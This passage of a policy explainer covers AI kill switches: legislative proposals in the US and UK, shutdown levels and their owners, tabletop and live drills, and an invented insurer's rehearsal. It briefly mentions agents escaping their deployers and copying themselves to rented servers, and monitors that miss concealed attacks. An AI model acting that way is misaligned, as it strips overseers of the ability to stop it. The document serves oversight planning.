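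Such a control would not depend on who had published the model. But unless the chip could recognize which model it was running, the control would stop every model on it, including harmless ones. According to Axios, the think tank says existing versions of the technology need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips have it. A fault in the service that sent the messages could also stop many data centres at once.

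For now, only whoever runs a downloaded model can switch it off, which offers no protection against someone who wants to keep a dangerous one running.

### Where a switch can act and who controls it

AI runs on equipment that belongs to several companies, so Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe kill switches at several levels. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. The table below lists levels from their analysis, each with the intervention owner one would usually expect.

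| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Data centre operator |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network operator |
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer's key | Close the service to everyone | Company hosting the model |
| Harness, the software through which a model uses tools | Remove one tool | Stop every agent that uses it | Deployer or maker of the harness |

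The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal uses a commercial model, its host can suspend the account without affecting other customers. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures, which several owners would have to coordinate.

If such an agent copied itself to a rented server, the copy would keep running even if the developer shut down its entire service. The server's owner could stop it by cutting the power. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could give orders only to companies that met the bill's conditions, and many companies that rent out servers would not. The bill also provides no backup like the one required of EU trading venues, which must be able to cancel a firm's trading orders if the firm can't.

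Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible, but thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Those measures work only if defenders know which cable to unplug, and they need an inventory or a log to find that out.

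### Other American proposals

On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals, along with Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey.

The main difference between these proposals is their legal force. A governor's order can direct state agencies without a vote, but it generally can't place a new duty on private companies unless an existing law allows it. Either bill could create such a duty nationwide, but only if Congress passes it. Some of the proposals would also let officials order companies to use their switches, which is a much larger step than requiring the switches to exist. A legislator could reasonably support one without the other.

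The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, deals with the stage before a shutdown. It would require large developers to prepare model cards, risk management plans and continuing assessments, and would create a national standard for reporting potentially catastrophic risks, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The article supports a kill switch and treats the two bills as complementary. They are, because model cards and risk plans could help officials decide what to shut down but would not give anyone the means to do it.

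Hall reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 15 September. Neither it nor the Senate bill nor Kean's bill seems to have come to a vote by early December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Britain's amendment and the government's refusal

In Britain, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative member of Parliament, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would put a kill switch in data centres. He wrote it with the campaign group ControlAI, which also supports Lieu's bill. Computer Weekly reported that 11 members of Parliament supported the amendment.

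The UK amendment would allow regulations giving a minister last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. It would also define superintelligence in law, possibly for the first time, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

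Disobeying the regulations would be a crime, and officials could receive powers to close premises and turn off systems. The text published by ControlAI also provides for rules requiring a data centre to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before restarting. This is better than the American bill, which does not define what a company must do to be allowed to restart. But a data centre may serve hundreds of unrelated customers, so shutting one down could do far more damage than suspending a single model.

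In early September, members of the House of Lords joined the campaign for a kill switch, which they wanted as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). A second objection soon followed, that British companies also depend too heavily on foreign technology. For this reason, Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, considers the proposal only half a solution.

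The UK government rejected the kill switch proposal on 11 September. The Cabinet Office argued that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubted that cutting off access would protect Britain from superintelligent AI built in the United States. Parliament could still pass the amendment, but the government's opposition makes that unlikely, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

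The Cabinet Office's argument is strong for a model that attacks Britain from abroad. It is much weaker for a faulty system running in a British data centre, because a British official could stop that system regardless of what happened elsewhere. A shutoff that works only in Britain could still be useful, just as most safety equipment is useful even though it protects only the building it is in.

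A week before the refusal, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill, intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

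The government's clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse. These are mainly powers to investigate and test, so they would help officials understand a dangerous system but not give them Sobel's switch. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one day, 26 October, to examine it. Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models, citing research in which developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US.

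### The case for a legal requirement

Supporters mainly argue that a shutoff control has to exist before anyone needs it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, points out that no law guarantees developers can stop their most powerful systems. Engineers can't reliably add that ability during an incident, as the improvised shutdowns at Amazon's customers suggest. The cost of complying also looks modest for a company with $500 million in revenue, which probably has most of the necessary controls already.

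Commercial pressure strengthens the case for the most controversial part of the bill, which would let an official order a company to use its kill switch. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a switch even where building one is trivial. Requiring them to maintain a switch would not change that incentive, but the official's power to order its use would.

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation. It is easy to agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, and the poll is much weaker evidence that voters would trust a particular Secretary of Homeland Security to operate the switch.

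### Who decides, and what stops with the AI

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that legislators have left it unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official who could use it and lists the incidents that would justify doing so, but it is vaguer about what to shut off. The Secretary could choose anything from one account to an entire system, as long as the action was proportionate.

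Critics also fear that a government would use the power against companies it dislikes, and the Anthropic order gives them some reason. Alan Rozenshtein noted in Lawfare that officials reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Secretary of Defense celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. None of this proves that the government acted out of hostility, but a company in Anthropic's position could hardly rule it out.

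Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off. Lieu's bill partly provides one, with a list of incidents, a report to Congress and a way to go to court. But it doesn't change export control law, so officials could still use that law to avoid the new procedure. Congress would have to limit this use of export controls too if it wanted the safeguards to apply every time.

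If the Secretary ordered the insurer's supplier to shut down the hosted model, the insurer would lose its claims assistant and its renewal letters at the same time. The supplier would have to notify the insurer only as far as practicable, so notice might come after the service had stopped. The bill would require the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it would not guarantee ordinary businesses any notice.

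The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would bring about a disaster. That is too strong as a general claim, because suppliers can already turn off hosted models and that ability has not caused a disaster. But a switch that stops a model used by millions of people is a good target for an attacker. Companies would have to protect it as carefully as the model's weights, perhaps by requiring two people to authorize the broadest actions.

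Some researchers object to the image of a switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to describe an ecosystem of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". Bill Gates is more worried about people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and considers a kill switch insufficient (Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026)). These are good reasons to have other safeguards in addition to a switch, rather than in place of one.

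Detection is the more serious practical difficulty. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An official can't order a shutdown over concealed behaviour nobody has noticed, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not require companies to monitor for it.

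OpenAI has changed its own procedure since July. When its monitor raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anyone who wants to keep the agent running therefore has to justify doing so, whereas under Lieu's bill the government has to determine that an incident has occurred before it can order anything to stop. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious shutdowns to be automatic.

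## Rehearsing a shutdown, 2024 to 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act would not require companies to test their switches before an emergency, and an untested switch can fail for simple reasons. Engineers may have deleted the flag in a clean-up, or a newer program may reach the model by a route the flag does not cover. The person with authority to use it may have left. Inventories also go wrong without anyone noticing, as auditors found at the IRS. These faults cause no trouble in normal operation, so an organization usually discovers them in a rehearsal or an incident.

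A rehearsal can be a discussion or a live drill. In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, people hear about an invented incident and say what they would do. In a live drill, somebody turns the AI off and the fallback takes over real work. A tabletop takes an hour or an afternoon and can't hurt customers, and it is good at revealing problems such as two managers each expecting the other to decide. But it doesn't test whether the AI can actually be turned off.

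### Tabletop exercises

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, according to CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure firms that were adding AI to their operations took part in a second exercise in September, which tested a draft playbook for cooperating on such incidents.

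CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the exercises' aims, which mostly concerned sharing information, but not how well participants did. Outsiders can't tell how long participants took to identify the affected system, or whether they could have shut it down.

Lucas, who works on AI security, praised the first exercise in *Thoughts* but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. Lucas would start with what information each party lacks and why others hesitate to share it, since the companies in such a group may be one another's customers, competitors and suppliers. An insurer could likewise make its own exercise more useful by asking whether its supplier would confirm a model's version within an hour.

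RAND published fuller results in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through computers worldwide. The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. They also wanted a ready plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out.

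*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals carried out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

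Players' opinions about invented crises are weak evidence of what would work in a real one, but better evidence of which decisions nobody has made yet. Some of those decisions are easy to make. For example, the insurer could agree in advance that five complaints about the same wrong answer within an hour justify turning off answers about coverage.

Companies can run much smaller exercises. In-Q-Tel (2026) offers a 60-minute role-play about AI failures. Saul recommends including the model's engineers and the business owners. Saul also recommends making analysts fetch the logs they say they would use, which tests part of the preparation without switching anything off.

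AI developers also hold exercises, but their customers learn little from them. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Curi also reports that AI executives are privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, mainly by educating members of Congress.

### Live drills in ordinary software

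Web companies have deliberately turned off their own working systems for years. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes Google's disaster drills. In the first, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40 callers. A tabletop exercise might have revealed that staff did not know the plan, but Google found the line's limit because people actually called in.

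Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to make repairs. Because the engineers expect to lose a server on any day, they have to build services that keep running without it.

Facebook had practised taking whole data centres offline before its outage of 4 October 2021, which lasted about six hours. Janardhan (2021), in *More details about the October 4 outage*, credits those drills with teaching staff how to restore services without overloading them. But the outage took down the network between the data centres, which Facebook had never practised losing, and disabled many of the tools that engineers normally used to investigate outages. The outage began with a command meant to assess the network's capacity, so tests on running systems need their own safeguards.

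A live drill for AI also requires somebody to read what the fallback model produces. It is enough to check that a replacement server responds, but a fallback model can respond promptly and be wrong.

### Losing a model that someone else controls

A deployer also has to rehearse a shutdown it did not choose. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an export control order it received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It announced the shutdown the same day and restored access on 1 July, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Businesses that relied on either model had almost no warning and lost access for nearly three weeks.

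Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who had already tested its prompts on one of them could have switched that evening. A spare model from the same supplier would have been enough in this case, but it is usually a poor fallback because it would not help if a court order, a bankruptcy or an outage stopped the whole supplier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a rival's newest model may not be a safe choice either. A better spare is probably a second supplier's model that has been on general sale for some time.

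Responders may depend on the lost model themselves. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that within three days of the order, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders had called for its reversal because it hurt the people who defend computer systems. If the insurer's engineers use a model to search logs, they need to know how to search them without it.

For the claims assistant, a second supplier is useful only if the insurer has done several things beforehand:

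- **Access:** a signed contract that covers customers' personal data, and a working key with a high enough usage limit. Many other customers may be moving to the same supplier that day.
- **Prompts:** a version of the system prompt for the second model, because a model may follow the same instructions differently. The engineers can run their 50 standard questions on it every month.
- **Search:** a plan for the document store. If the first supplier also computes the embeddings used to search it, the search will fail along with the chat.
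- **People:** staff who still know how to do the work by hand, which they will forget unless they practise.

The insurer can get some of this practice at no extra risk when a supplier retires a model on schedule. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists shutdowns of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. A customer who moves to the spare model a week before such a date gets a live drill and can still return to the old model.

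Contracts can help customers stop a supplier's AI and prepare for the supplier stopping it. Some companies already ask suppliers for the power to stop an AI product, says Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. They need the supplier's help because they can't shut down a system that runs on somebody else's computers. The insurer could ask for the right to have an AI feature switched off while the rest of the product keeps working, a contact who is available at night, and six months' notice before a model retires. No contract could have secured advance notice of the June order, which took effect immediately. In such a case, a supplier can at most promise to tell its customers as soon as it knows.

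Bhargava adds that a company with these powers still has to decide how, when and at what level to use them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that developers and their customers may also need a way to check users' nationality. Such a check might have let Anthropic cut off fewer people.

### The insurer's rehearsal

Suppose the invented insurer holds a live drill on Tuesday 1 December 2026. An internal auditor writes the scenario and spends the previous week working out by hand which systems it affects, to have a correct answer to check the drill's results against. Staff know that a drill will happen that week but not when or about what. Five claims handlers are on standby, and the auditor will end the drill if more than 100 claims are waiting.

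At 10:00 the auditor, posing as the publisher of the open-weight model behind the home-claims classifier, sends a message marked as a drill. It says that someone planted false entries in the forum comments used to train the model.

| Step | Finished | Minutes taken | Problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the report | 10:14 | 14 | It went to a shared inbox that staff rarely check |
| Search of the records | 10:45 | 31 | One affected model had no AIBOM |
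| Decision | 11:03 | 18 | The list of who may act left out the classifier |
| Switch | 11:05 | 2 | None |
| Fallback starts | 11:17 | 12 | Two of the five handlers could not log in |
| Check that it worked | 11:46 | 29 | Claims made by phone still reached the classifier |

The search of the AIBOMs took two minutes and found the home-claims classifier and the claims assistant that contains it. The engineer on duty then noticed a cross-reference in the model inventory to a motor-claims classifier still under development, and spent the other 29 minutes reaching its developer to ask which model it was built on. It was built on the same model, and adding it completed the list.

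The insurer had written down who could turn off the whole assistant but not who could turn off the classifier alone. The engineer eventually reached the risk analyst, who chose to stop the classifier because it could trigger payments. The analyst left the chat running because the hosted model had no connection to the tainted data.

The most valuable step was the check, in which the auditor submitted test claims through the website and by phone, labelled so that no one would pay them. The website claims went to the handlers, but the phone claims were still scored because the call-centre software sent them directly to the classifier. The inventory entry mentioned only website claims. The engineer blocked all requests at the classifier's own server, and the auditor repeated the test. The shutdown took 106 minutes, including two to press the switch. Without the check, the insurer would have recorded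 65 minutes.

The classifier stayed off until three that afternoon. Handlers needed six minutes per claim rather than the planned four, so sorting 600 claims a day by hand would take 60 hours and eight people instead of five. A discussion, or a drill that ended as soon as the fallback started, would not have revealed this. The head of claims and the risk analyst then approved the restart together. In a real incident, they would have waited for tests of the classifier.

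These mistakes are invented, although the phone route resembles the server that Knight Capital's technician missed. After fixing them, the insurer should repeat the drill under worse conditions, such as losing the hosted model early on a Friday evening while the head of claims is on holiday.

### Measuring readiness

The drill gives the insurer numbers it can compare from year to year.

| Measure | The insurer's result | How it can mislead |
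|---|---|---|
| AI tools with an owner and a switch tested in the past year | 24 of 80 (30%) | It leaves out tools nobody has listed |
| Time to list every affected system | 45 minutes from the report | A quick list may be incomplete |
| Time to a confirmed stop | 106 minutes | Nights and weekends may be slower |
| Work the fallback can handle | 400 of 600 claims a day | Quality may drop as staff tire |
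| Standard questions the spare model answers correctly | 46 of 50 | The four failures may matter most |

If the insurer has about 120 AI tools, as it estimated from its web logs and survey, the first measure falls from 30% to 20%. Managers could also raise it by testing only the easiest switches. An auditor would get a more reliable result by picking tools at random, with more weight on those that can make payments or refuse claims. The second measure needs a correct list prepared in advance, or nobody can tell whether the responder found everything.

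There is little evidence that these preparations reduce harm from AI incidents. Saul says, from long experience, that the teams that respond fastest prepared better and don't have more tools or people. But Saul gives no figures, and companies that prepare well may also be better run in other ways. Google and Facebook judged their own drills, and their systems were not language models. In ISACA's poll, 32% thought they could halt an AI system within an hour, but this was their opinion rather than a measured time.

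Better evidence would come from comparing the damage from similar incidents at organizations that had and had not rehearsed, but companies rarely publish enough detail about their drills or losses. A drill can firmly establish only whether a particular switch and fallback worked on a particular day. That justifies testing at least once a year for a classifier that pays claims, but it hardly justifies frequent live drills for a tool that summarizes meetings.
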